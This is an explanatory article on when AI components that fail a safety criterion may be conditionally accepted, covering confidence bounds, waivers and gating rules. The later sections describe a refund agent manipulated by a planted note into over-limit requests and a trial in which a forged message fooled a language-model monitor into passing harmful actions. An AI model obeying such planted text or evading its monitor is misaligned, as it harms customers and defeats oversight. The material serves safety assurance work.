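# Conditional acceptance of AI components that fail a safety criterion

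## What it means for an AI component to fail an assurance criterion

Conditional acceptance is permission to use an AI component that has failed a safety criterion, with restrictions and safeguards and a written record of the failure, until a set date when the component is judged again. The component is a part of a machine or software service that runs on a trained model, and the criterion is a standard set before the part is tested. The organisation responsible can instead leave the component out. Whether conditional acceptance is sensible depends a good deal on the kind of failure the tests found, and telling the kinds apart requires a few terms and a little statistics.

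### The basic terms

An AI component is a part of a larger system that relies on a trained model for its behaviour, such as the program that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the component broadly to include the model, the hardware that runs it, and the processing before and after it.

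The system is the whole that acts in the world, such as a car with its cameras, route planner and brakes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, also includes permissions, safeguards and the operating context in the system. A model that behaves acceptably on its own can overstep its authority once someone connects it to tools and untrusted data.

An assurance criterion is a condition, fixed before testing, that a component must be shown to meet before anyone relies on it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give an example for the stop-sign detector: it must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. To derive such a figure, they start with the number of missed signs that would be tolerable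 in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divide it by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. The result is the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera takes many frames of each sign, the required detection rate per frame can be lower than the rate per sign. The 80-metre range is based on the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions.

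The same detector in a slower car could therefore face a different criterion. Paterson and colleagues insist that safety claims hold only for a particular system in particular surroundings. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that what robustness evidence can support depends on the system boundary, the operating conditions and the acceptance criteria.

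A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the car, one branch of the argument might support the claim "the car stops at stop signs" with the detector's test results and the data behind them.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards whose effect has been shown by evidence. If the car also carries a map of surveyed stop signs, and tests show how many missed signs the map catches, the residual risk comes from the signs that both the detector and the map miss. Srivastava wants this risk recorded either as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that it cannot be estimated, and never implicitly treated as zero.

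### Why trained components miss criteria that conventional software can meet

Engineers can usually specify what conventional software should do for every input and trace each requirement into the code. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that this is not possible for trained components because machine learning is used largely for tasks that nobody can specify in full. An engineer can ask for a detector that finds humans in an image but cannot list every arrangement of pixels that counts as a human. The training data take the place of the specification, and they may differ from what the engineer meant without anyone noticing. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a drive from York to London, in which a human driver fills in the unstated details along the way, whereas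 in an autonomous vehicle the machine makes those decisions.

As Adelard states explicitly, a trained component will therefore fail any absolute requirement, such as "detect every person". A criterion it could meet has to specify a range of inputs and a tolerable level of error.

An AI component that fails a criterion is also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and retest whatever depends on it, but the developer of a trained model has to change the data or the learning algorithm and train again. Retraining alters the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well before. Adelard expects almost any such change to require complete revalidation, and the retrained component may have new faults.

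It may seem odd to speak of error rates at all, since a model that no longer learns is deterministic. The same image always produces the same answer. Pai resolves this by placing the chance in the inputs. Each possible input x is one that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and the probability of failure is the combined frequency, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x),

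where 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The rate thus depends on the place of use as much as on the model. Move a detector to a building with different lighting and Pr(x) changes, and the failure rate with it, though the model is exactly as it was.

An object detector's error rates can change when its inputs change after release. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term covariate shift for a change in the mix of inputs, for example through new environmental conditions, and label shift for a change in how often each kind of object appears. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score and discards detections that score below a threshold. According to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), the same threshold gives different rates of missed objects and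 false alarms under blur, noise or fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a detector trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. The developers had tuned its thresholds on data like the training data, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate on other data.

The comparison slightly favours conventional software, because some of the difference in pass rates will come from a difference in the criteria. Pai points out that civil aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead call for rigour in development, in proportion to the potential harm. Conventional code there is therefore judged by how people built it. For trained components, Adelard finds it hard to say what good development practice would consist of, and Pai expects aviation rules to require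 numerical targets.

### Refuted and unresolved criteria

A component fails a criterion if the criterion is either refuted, meaning the evidence shows that the component violates it, or unresolved, meaning the evidence is too weak to show whether the component meets it. Srivastava uses both terms, and treats a criterion about a rate as supported only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is at or below a limit fixed before the test. He says nobody has validated his method empirically, but the statistics it uses are standard and do not depend on the rest of the method.

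The upper confidence bound is, roughly, the worst true rate that the test results still leave plausible. It is easiest to work out for a test without failures. Suppose that a detector misses a person with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a miss is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run becomes as improbable as 1 − c, where c is the confidence level. Solving (1 − p)^n = 1 − c gives

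p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, 29 trials without a failure bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.10, 299 bring it below 0.01, and 2,995 bring it below 0.001. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of failure-free trials. Its example sets a limit of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion failure-free trials to show by sampling alone.

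The confidence level and the limit are separate choices. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on the reliability of trained control policies, links the confidence level to statistical uncertainty and the limit to risk tolerance. An organisation can shorten the test by relaxing either one. Relaxing the limit means tolerating a detector that misses more people, while lowering the confidence level increases the chance of being wrong about how many it misses.

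A test that allows no failures often rejects good components. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit of 0.001, would still miss at least one person in 2,995 trials about 78% of the time. Testers therefore need a bound that allows for some failures, and the usual one is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* also uses. With k failures in n trials and a confidence level of c, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability 1 − c. The lower bound is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. If even the lower bound is above the limit, the data show at confidence level c that the component does not meet the criterion. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the lower bound has at least the stated confidence level for any number of independent trials. The bound is slightly conservative because failures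 come in whole numbers.

All these figures assume independent trials drawn from real operating conditions, and independence is easy to lose. Pai's worked example is a detector that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows it to leave a sign unconfirmed at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. The component takes 12 images of a sign and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them show it. If the images were independent, a detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten would meet that limit comfortably, because it would miss the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images only about once in 20,000 times.

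But neighbouring video frames are almost the same picture, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all twelve images succeed or fail together, the component would leave one sign in ten unconfirmed, which is 500 times the limit. Pai grants that the images are correlated, but says he assumes independence only to derive the requirements, and that whoever verifies the component must use real, correlated sequences.

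The other half of the assumption, about real operating conditions, is no safer. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* assumes that the distribution of inputs in use is known exactly, and leaves the case where it must be estimated for later work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to model how often each class of situation occurs in operation and re-weight the test results to match. This corrects for situations that the testers sampled too rarely or too often, but not for situations they never tested.

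### The warehouse truck

To put numbers to the distinction, suppose a warehouse operator wants to run a driverless truck among its workers. A machine-learned detector looks for people in the truck's camera images, and the truck brakes when the detector reports someone in its path. The operator, truck and test results are invented, but the type of vehicle is familiar. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) reports that most industrial driverless vehicles carry 1 to 8 tons and reach 2 to 3 metres per second. The case study in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) is a vehicle that patrols a warehouse and may meet workers there.

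Before the test, the operator set the criterion that the detector may miss at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters, at 95% one-sided confidence. An encounter is an occasion when a person is in the truck's path. A miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to report the person in time for the truck to stop. A miss does not always lead to injury, since the person may step aside.

The operator runs 2,000 trials and the detector misses 2 people. The observed miss rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly the limit, but the criterion is unresolved because the bounds on the true rate fall on either side of that limit. The upper bound is about 0.0031. A detector with three times the permitted miss rate would still do this well or better about one time in twenty. The lower bound is about 0.0002, so the true miss rate could also be a fifth of the limit. If the detector had missed 9 people, the lower bound would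 have been about 0.0023, more than twice the limit, and the criterion would have been refuted.

| Misses in 2,000 trials | Lower bound | Upper bound | Criterion (limit 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0015 | unresolved |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0031 | unresolved |
| 6 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 | refuted |
| 9 | 0.0023 | 0.0078 | refuted |

(Each bound is one-sided, at 95% confidence.)

The top row shows a flaw in the operator's plan. Even with no misses in 2,000 trials, the upper bound would have been 0.0015, which is above the limit, so the test could show that the component fails the criterion but never that it meets it. Six misses would be enough to show failure, and any smaller number would be inconclusive. To pass with two misses, the operator would have needed about 6,300 independent trials. If twenty workers each walk past the truck a hundred times, in the same aisle and the same clothes, their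 2,000 encounters are not independent and are equivalent to far fewer trials.

More testing could show whether the detector with 2 misses meets the criterion. After 9 misses, more testing would be of little use, because it would most likely confirm that the detector misses too many people, and only a different detector or a different task would help. The result with 2 misses leaves the criterion unresolved, which is not evidence of safety, because the detector may be the one that misses three people in a thousand. The operator in the example has this result and would like to put the truck to work before anyone could finish a longer test.

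## Accept, conditionally accept, reject

Once the tests are over, somebody has to decide whether the component goes to work. The decision can be acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

### The three verdicts

| | Accept | Conditionally accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | The whole intended use | Use within stated limits and with stated safeguards, until a stated date | No use |
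| Evidence it needs | The component meets every criterion | The size of the shortfall, as far as the tests show it, and the effect of the safeguards | A refuted or unresolved criterion is enough |
| Who may give it | The person in charge of the assessment | Someone who answers for the possible harm and can stop the work | Either of them |
| How it ends | The component or its use changes | The date passes, or someone breaks a condition, and use must stop | Someone presents new evidence, a changed component or a different use |

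Rejection is the default. It does not require proof that the component is dangerous, and a conditional acceptance that lapses reverts to rejection. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) takes the same position on designs that AI systems produce for safety-critical engineering. Insufficient evidence for a design should lead to rejection, a fallback declared in advance or a decision by an authorised person, but never to silent acceptance.

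Acceptance takes little judgement, because the organisation set the criteria before the test and the assessor only has to compare the results with them. Conditional acceptance takes more, because someone has to judge whether the safeguards make up for the shortfall. The people who built the component have an interest in the answer, so where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava requires an approver who is neither the evaluator nor the business owner. That approver can still decide wrongly. Tan claims that such a procedure guarantees who made the decision, but makes no claim about how likely the decision is to be correct.

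### A near miss with only two verdicts

Suppose a chemical store wants a program to read the hazard labels on incoming drums and choose a bay for each, to keep acid away from bleach. The store allows at most 1 misread label in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and tests the program on 10,000 drums. The program misreads 5, so the upper bound on its error rate is 0.00105 and the criterion is unresolved. With 4 misreads, the bound would have been 0.00092 and the program would have passed.

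If the store can only accept or reject, it has to reject a program whose observed error rate is half the limit, even though the program might have been usable with a worker checking the acid and bleach drums by eye. Alternatively, somebody might re-examine the five misreads, decide that the drum with a torn label wasn't a fair test, and exclude it, after which the program passes. It is hard to know how common such passes are, because they leave the same paperwork as legitimate ones.

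In Tan's case study, the assessment kept to its criteria despite favourable results. An AI system wrote the program that draws a segment of a wing spar, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The computed stresses in the spar also looked favourable. Such a computation divides the part into a mesh of small elements, and engineers can rely on the result only once a finer mesh no longer changes it much. Tan had fixed in advance what evidence of this the stress criteria required. Where that evidence was insufficient, the criteria did not pass, even with good stress values, and went to an engineer for judgement. This is a single case run by the framework's own author, but the good values did create a real temptation to pass the criteria.

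Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, simulated the effect of a middle verdict. Their gate, which an IT consulting firm uses, decides whether a company should release a new version of a system that answers questions from the company's documents. The simulation compares it with a simple gate that releases the new version if its pass rate on the test cases is at most 3 percentage points below the old version's. The AGO gate instead estimates how likely it is, given the results, that the new version is worse by more than 3 points:

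ρ = Pr(p_new < p_old − 0.03 | data).

The stricter setting blocks the release if ρ is at least 0.8, sends it to a person if ρ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and otherwise allows it. The researchers ran 1,000 comparisons for each combination of true quality and number of test cases.

| New version's true pass rate | Test cases | Simple gate releases | Simple gate refuses | AGO gate releases | AGO gate sends to a person | AGO gate blocks |
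|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 20 | 41.8% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points lower | 200 | 29.3% | 70.7% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| unchanged | 20 | 59.7% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| unchanged | 200 | 82.1% | 17.9% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points higher | 20 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points higher | 200 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

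With 20 test cases, the simple gate rejects 40% of the versions that are exactly as good as the old one, while the AGO gate rejects only 10%. The AGO gate also releases fewer worse versions. Both improvements come from handing doubtful cases to people, whose decisions the simulation does not include. If they approved everything that reached them, 80% of the worse versions would get through at 20 test cases, nearly twice as many as with the simple gate. The benefit of a middle verdict also depends on the thresholds for using it. When the researchers sent releases to a person only from ρ = 0.5 upwards, the AGO gate let through about as many worse versions as the simple gate did.

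### Waivers, concessions and other exceptions

Engineers have several older words for letting through something that has not passed, and people often use them interchangeably. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules for deciding when the work of AI agents may go forward, for example when their code may go into a product or when a factory may make the circuit board they designed. He distinguishes five of the older words, and the chemical store can illustrate all five.

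A waiver suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time. For example, the store might drop its limit on misreads in the hall where it keeps empty drums during the two weeks of its annual stocktake, so the program would have no limit to violate there. Under conditional acceptance, the criterion still applies and the program still fails it.

A concession accepts a known defect in a specific case. For example, the store might keep one of its four scanners in service even though that scanner has a scratched lens and misreads more labels than the limit allows. Conditional acceptance can also cover a criterion that is merely unresolved, and it requires safeguards that make up for the shortfall, which the definition of a concession does not.

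A dispensation changes only when an obligation is due. If the program's supplier owed the store a test report before the first day of use, a dispensation might let it deliver the report at the end of the month. Conditional acceptance often also allows missing evidence to arrive later, but it requires protection in the meantime.

Residual-risk acceptance means that someone knowingly accepts the possible consequences of the risk that remains after the safeguards. The store's manager might sign a statement that a few drums a year may still reach the wrong bay despite a worker's checks, and that the store will bear that risk. The test result is still a fail after she signs. Every conditional acceptance has to include this step, because safeguards always leave some risk.

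Finally, deferral leaves the decision open and authorises nothing. The store waits for the results of a test on 50,000 drums, and its workers go on reading the labels themselves. This amounts to rejecting the program for now. Koch wants evaluators of such decision systems to test whether the system treats a deferral or a risk acceptance as a waiver when someone falsely presents it as one.

Under Koch's rules, every unresolved mandatory item needs a current exception from a person whose identity and authority the system has checked, and the result is then recorded as "waived", never as "pass". Nobody can waive certain things, including the link between a decision and the exact version it covers. Koch has shown that software can apply these rules to prepared examples, but he does not claim that they reduce defects in real products.

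### Schemes with more than three outcomes

Srivastava distinguishes five outcomes, which he calls dispositions.

| Disposition | What it permits | Nearest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Operation within a stated boundary | Accept |
| Restrict | Operation within explicit limits while evidence is incomplete | Conditionally accept |
| Escalate | Nothing new, until a higher authority decides | Reject for now |
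| Remediate | No extension of use, until the team has repaired the fault and an independent retest has followed | Reject until repaired |
| Stop | Nothing; the organisation withdraws the system | Reject |

If a component is not yet in use, Escalate, Remediate and Stop all keep it out of use and differ only in what has to happen next. If it is already in use, Stop ends that use, while Escalate and Remediate only prevent the organisation from extending it.

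Srivastava's eight rules set the conditions for a Deploy or a Restrict. The permission must name the person who gave it and state its date and expiry (rule 1). It must also list the events that would invalidate it and the monitoring that would detect them (rule 2). Rule 3 forbids a Deploy if the tests have refuted any material claim about the system, or if an absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved. Rule 4 forbids one if an unresolved claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm. Rule 5 limits what a Restrict may cover, and for severe or irreversible harms it requires a proven safeguard that blocks the path to the people affected.

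A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works, and something outside the model must enforce the limits on the system's authority (rule 6). For severe or irreversible harms, some of the evidence must come from outside the team that builds or operates the system, and the approver must be independent in the way described above (rule 7). The record must include the residual risk, and insurance does not count as reducing harm (rule 8). An exception to any rule needs a reason, an approver and an expiry, and does not change the status of the evidence.

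Deploy is a little looser than acceptance. Rule 4 covers only severe or irreversible harms, so Srivastava would allow a Deploy while a claim about a lesser harm is unresolved. Under the definitions above, that is a conditional acceptance, because the component has still not met a criterion. The verdict can then depend heavily on who classes a harm as minor. Srivastava guards against one abuse by judging severity as if there were no safeguards, so that nobody can cite a control to lower a harm's rating. He also warns that the rules test only the record, so an unsafe system with poor tests can satisfy all eight.

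The AGO gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". It applies several measures to each test case. The user decides whether each measure can block a release, can trigger a review or is only for information. Some failures, such as leaked personal data, block the release whatever the user has chosen, and a single blocked case blocks the whole version. A case with no results at all is not evaluable, and one such case prevents the version from being promoted automatically. Zeloni and colleagues call this "no implicit pass" and apply the same principle to the language model that grades the answers. If that model returns a garbled score, the gate records an error and requires human review, because a zero would look the same as the score for a disastrous answer.

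Manual review differs from conditional acceptance because it permits nothing until a consultant has decided. The rule against implicit passes does not help when evidence is present but worthless. Zeloni and colleagues had two older OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4o, grade the same 1,200 answers for faithfulness to the source documents. The cheaper gpt-4.1-nano returned a well-formed score every time, but its scores separated faithful from unfaithful answers only slightly better than chance, at 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. gpt-4o reached 0.783 overall, ranging from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject. The researchers therefore require a comparison with human judgements for every new field of use before a model's grades may influence a decision.

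*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes missing evidence from unfavorable evidence. It adopts four grades from financial auditing. One means that the assessors did not get enough access to judge the system, and another means that they had access and found it below the industry's baseline. The grades describe a system but do not by themselves authorize its use.

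The idea of recording a failure without letting it decide the outcome is older than these schemes. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of a German catalogue from 2021, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) have assessors record a discrepancy whenever a system misses a criterion or meets it only in part. The system does not automatically fail as a result. The assessors consider the discrepancy when they judge a whole dimension, such as reliability or fairness, and then when they judge all six dimensions together. At that final stage, they may tolerate it if it is within reasonable limits and there is a plausible case that trade-offs made it unavoidable. For example, developers might fall short on transparency to keep a system secure, because a system that explains its workings more fully may be easier to attack.

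The catalogue's test for tolerating a gap is more lenient than conditional acceptance because it includes neither a safeguard nor a date for reviewing the gap. A trade-off may explain why a gap exists, but it does not protect anyone from the consequences.

### Hard cases

Organisations often use a component before it has passed and call this a pilot. A pilot of a component that has met all its criteria is a small-scale acceptance. If the component has missed a criterion, the pilot is a conditional acceptance, provided that the pilot has safeguards, limits and an end date.

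Srivastava uses the invented example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 trials, a note planted among its documents induced it to request a refund above its limit. The company added a separate check on the server, which stopped all 60 attempts in a forced test. That puts the upper bound on the check's failure rate at 6% per attempt, against a limit of 10% for the pilot. The agent had not yet worked under realistic conditions, so whether an unauthorised refund could go through in real operation was still unresolved. Srivastava therefore rules out a Deploy and allows a pilot with 5% of customer requests for 30 days. The server check provides the protection, and the 5% share only limits how many customers a failure could affect. The criterion will remain unresolved if the pilot produces no useful evidence.

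A beta release is harder to classify because it often differs from a full release only in warning users that the product is unfinished. The warning may make some users more careful, but it does not protect bystanders who never see it or reduce the component's error rate. A beta release qualifies as conditional acceptance if the developer has named the failed criterion, adopted safeguards with a demonstrated effect and set an end date. Otherwise, the developer has released a component it should have rejected.

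Approval "subject to monitoring" sounds like conditional acceptance, but it is a rejection until someone adds a review date. Without a date, nobody has to return to the failed criterion unless something goes wrong. The component stays in use until someone shows that it is dangerous, even though it was supposed to be shown safe first. A date is needed even if it is arbitrary and constant monitoring is more informative than a scheduled review, because a monitor that has stopped working also reports no problems. Srivastava treats silence from a part of the system that nobody monitors as unresolved, never as evidence of safety. If the monitoring is good, a review on a fixed date will take little effort.

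The last case is lowering the criterion after the test. Suppose the chemical store, having seen the 5 misreads, raises its limit from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000. The upper bound of 0.00105 is now below the limit, so the program passes. The statistics are still sound, because the store can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.00105 whatever limit it sets. Leaving out the torn label would be worse, because it would also distort the error rate. The problem is the limit, which the store based on the number of misplaced drums it could tolerate, and the test has not changed that number.

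Koch forbids such a change in the current round. His scheme freezes the requirements, the acceptance criteria and the risk rating once verification begins. People may propose a different criterion based on what they have learned, but someone with authority has to review it, it has to be validated on data kept back for the purpose, and it applies only to later rounds. Sometimes the old limit was wrong, perhaps because the store derived it for a building with ten times as much acid, but the program has still not met the criterion that was in force. If the store wants to use the program before the next round, it can accept it conditionally and leave the failed result on the record.

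## Which failures can be compensated

Organisations set criteria for components to keep the risk of the whole system tolerable. Another part of the system can sometimes lower that risk by as much as the component's shortfall raises it, so a component can fail its criterion while the system remains acceptable. Each step of this argument for conditional acceptance holds only under certain conditions, and several recent proposals for certifying AI systems reject the idea that anything can offset a failed safety criterion.

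### What has to be true

The first premise treats a component criterion as a means to an end. This is clearly true of the stop-sign detector, whose required detection rate depends on how many missed signs are tolerable. The criterion also depends on the system's design. Pai analyses a learned component in a single-channel design, where a malfunction of any element disables the whole channel. He notes that such a design needs stricter targets for its elements than one with redundant or diverse parts. A component that fails its criterion in a single-channel system could therefore pass in a system with two channels.

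Safeguards cannot compensate for failing a criterion that protects something other than the system's level of risk. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposed certification method for healthcare robots, forbids storing video of patients without their renewed consent. Storing the video without that consent is itself the wrong that the rule exists to prevent, so no later safeguard can make up for it.

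The second premise needs a safeguard that acts between the component's failure and the harm. Srivastava writes the expected harm from one kind of failure as

E[harm] = Pr(F) · Pr(H | F) · E[S | H, F],

where F is the failure, H is the event that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. Repairing the component lowers the first factor, while a safeguard usually lowers the second. In an invented example, an AI agent fails in 4% of sessions and 80% of the failures cause harm, at an average cost of 60, so the expected harm is 1.92 per session. An independent limit check cuts the share of harmful failures to 1%. The average cost rises to 70, because the failures that still get through are the larger ones, but the expected harm drops to 0.028. The agent fails exactly as often as before. To achieve the same result by improving the agent alone, its developers would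 have to bring the failure rate down from 4% to about 0.06%.

The same arithmetic shows how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose the criterion allows a failure rate of L and the tests cannot exclude a rate as high as U. If the severity of the failures stays the same, the safeguard may let through at most L/U of those that would otherwise cause harm. The chemical store's label program had an upper bound of 0.00105 on its failure rate and a limit of 0.001, so a check that catches one harmful misread in twenty would be enough.

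However, the safeguard should be judged by how it performs when the component has failed, which may be much worse than usual. If the program misreads a torn label, the worker who checks it may misread it too. Srivastava therefore does not multiply the failure rates of two controls unless someone has shown that they fail independently. Two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time would fail together 2% of the time if they were independent. Without evidence of independence, they could fail together as much as 10% of the time, in which case the weaker control adds no protection.

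Controls often fail together because they share inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design that pairs a learned layer with a verified safety layer, is based on the principle that a function may inherit faults from another it depends on. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which a language model monitor scored an agent's proposed actions and halted any that scored 3 or more out of 10. When the testers forged a user message in the text the monitor read, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the monitor failed to halt it in 12 of 30 runs.

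An organisation can also count a safeguard only once. If engineers set a lower required detection rate because of the map of surveyed stop signs, the organisation cannot use the map again to justify accepting a detector that falls short of that rate.

The conclusion follows only if the risk of the whole system with the safeguard in place, including any new risk the safeguard introduces, stays within a limit the organisation set beforehand.

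### The case for gates that nothing can offset

Eide and Holt would refuse some components that this argument might admit. For a robot that helps patients move from bed to wheelchair, they require a minimum level, on a scale from 1 to 4, in each of five properties. Their example, System X, meets four of these minimums but reaches only level 2 in fall detection, where the minimum is 4, so they refuse to certify it. The table fills in the levels they don't specify.

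| Property | Required level | System X |
|---|---|---|
| Force control and grip | 3 | 4 |
| Fall detection | 4 | 2 |
| Detection of distress | 3 | 4 |
| Positioning | 3 | 3 |
| Communication and consent | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A certifier could combine these levels in two ways. An additive rule, also called compensatory, accepts the robot if a weighted sum of its scores q_i reaches a threshold θ:

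Σ w_i · q_i ≥ θ.

A conjunctive rule accepts it only if every score reaches its own minimum:

q_i ≥ r_i for every i.

With equal weights and a threshold of 3.2, System X passes the additive rule because its surplus in grip and distress detection offsets the two missing levels in fall detection. However, a robot that has not noticed a patient losing balance will not begin to support them. System X fails the conjunctive rule. Eide and Holt also object to adding the levels, because they are only ranks and nobody can say that one level of grip is equivalent to one level of fall detection.

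Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, applies the conjunctive rule to a licence that regulators and insurers could require before an AI system is deployed. Each deployment is scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A high-risk deployment must reach the minimum score on all five, and where human safety is at stake, the lower confidence bound of each score must also reach that minimum. He allows weighted sums only for low-risk administrative uses, partly because he expects developers to optimise whatever a certificate measures once they need it to enter a market. Under an additive rule, they could offset a low score on the hardest property with high scores on the easy ones.

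Zabolotnii explains why trade-offs that are harmless in other choices are dangerous between safety conditions. Someone who accepts a small hotel room because it is cheap is only expressing a preference. Making the same kind of trade-off between safety conditions means accepting a component that violates one because it meets another.

Introductory documentation from TypeSafe, a software vendor, uses the additive pattern. Its example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If a message is 85% likely to be a request for someone's credentials and the other signals are zero, it scores only 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 and goes through without review. Even a message that was certain to be such a request would score 0.45, still below the threshold. Another TypeSafe guide sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

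A lower threshold would have fixed the example. Zabolotnii considers signals that are either 0 or 1, where each signal is the only 1 in at least one case. He proves that the weighted sum then makes the same decisions as the conjunctive rule exactly when its threshold is positive and no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Any one signal is then enough for a refusal, so nothing can offset it. *Right-to-Act* (2026) claims that no choice of weights can prevent offsetting unless the score becomes a set of hard constraints. Its proof assumes that the other scores can reach the threshold without the failed condition. A strict enough threshold rules that out, which makes the score equivalent to a set of hard constraints.

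A geometric mean lies between the two rules. If four scores are perfect and the fifth is 0.2 out of 1, the ordinary average is 0.84 and the geometric mean is 0.72, which could still pass. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) both describe such a score and keep separate gates that override it.

The choice of rule matters less than the quality of the detectors. Zabolotnii constructed 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose, half of them faulty. With TypeSafe's weights and threshold, the additive rule let through 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked outright. The conjunctive rule let none of them through, and once he had tuned the additive rule, it let none through either. He then had OpenAI's Codex write 79 more faulty changes without seeing the gates' code. The conjunctive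 rule and the tuned additive rule let through the same 35. Excluding the cases that the detectors were never meant to catch, the conjunctive rule missed 16 of 62.

Conjunctive rules also leave plenty of room for judgement, because someone has to choose the minimum for each gate. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity rating for AI agents, the gates determine almost every level, and the researchers set the thresholds by judgement. Relaxing the safety gate by one point changes 13 ratings.

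### A high score is not a barrier

A safeguard may still make up for a failed component, but it has to prevent a particular failure from causing a particular harm. An additive score, by contrast, gives credit for good results wherever they occur. Accurate positioning can raise such a score, for example, but it does not catch a falling patient, as a harness might.

Two of the critics leave room for such measures. Saparning scores the deployment as a whole, including what the system may do, who supervises it and how someone can shut it down. He allows approval with conditions, such as a mandatory human veto. Adding the veto changes the deployment and therefore its scores, so a deployment that fell short on control might now reach the minimum without its other scores making up the difference. In Zabolotnii's scheme, a failed gate can lead to a retry, a different component or a human reviewer,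 who may resolve the failure or assume authority for the action under a recorded policy. Srivastava allows restricted use after a failure but refuses to combine his thirteen categories of evidence into a score. A conjunctive rule is compatible with compensation as long as its gates apply to the system together with its safeguards.

CRAB-H conflicts with conditional acceptance because it applies the gate to the robot itself. Eide and Holt require a qualified care worker at every transfer, ready to intervene, but they do not accept the worker's presence as a substitute for the robot's fall detection. Under their rule, System X fails even if tests show that a harness reliably prevents falls. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* is equally strict. It limits a document reader that fails a critical gate to research use, even though its next permission tier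 already requires a person to verify the critical fields.

Such strictness is reasonable because a team that has missed a criterion will look hard for a safeguard that lets it proceed, and may test the safeguard less severely than the component. But a robot can pass the fall-detection gate by catching all of 15 simulated losses of balance, and Eide and Holt estimate that such a robot could still miss about 19% of them. The certified robot therefore already depends on the care worker. Refusal can also do harm, as Zabolotnii acknowledges, because a system that stops whenever a gate fails may delay care or deny people a service.

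It seems better to require strong evidence that a safeguard works than to rule safeguards out. Srivastava requires the same standard of evidence for the claim that a control works as for the claim the control protects.

### A proven control on the harmful pathway

His rule 5 applies this standard to restricted use. The permission must specify its scope, duration, exposure limit and the people it covers. If a refuted or unresolved claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm, the permission must also specify a control that prevents the harm from reaching anyone. Something outside the model must enforce the control, and tests must have shown that the control meets limits fixed beforehand. A sound design on paper is not enough, and neither is a cap on the number of users.

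In the refund agent example, planted notes deceived the agent in 3 of 20 trials. This refuted the claim that a note cannot override the refund policy, though the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The company's own team also forced 25 over-limit requests towards the payment system. None went through, but the upper bound on the true success rate was 13.7%, above the pilot's limit of 10%, so it remained unresolved whether the protection on the server was sufficient.

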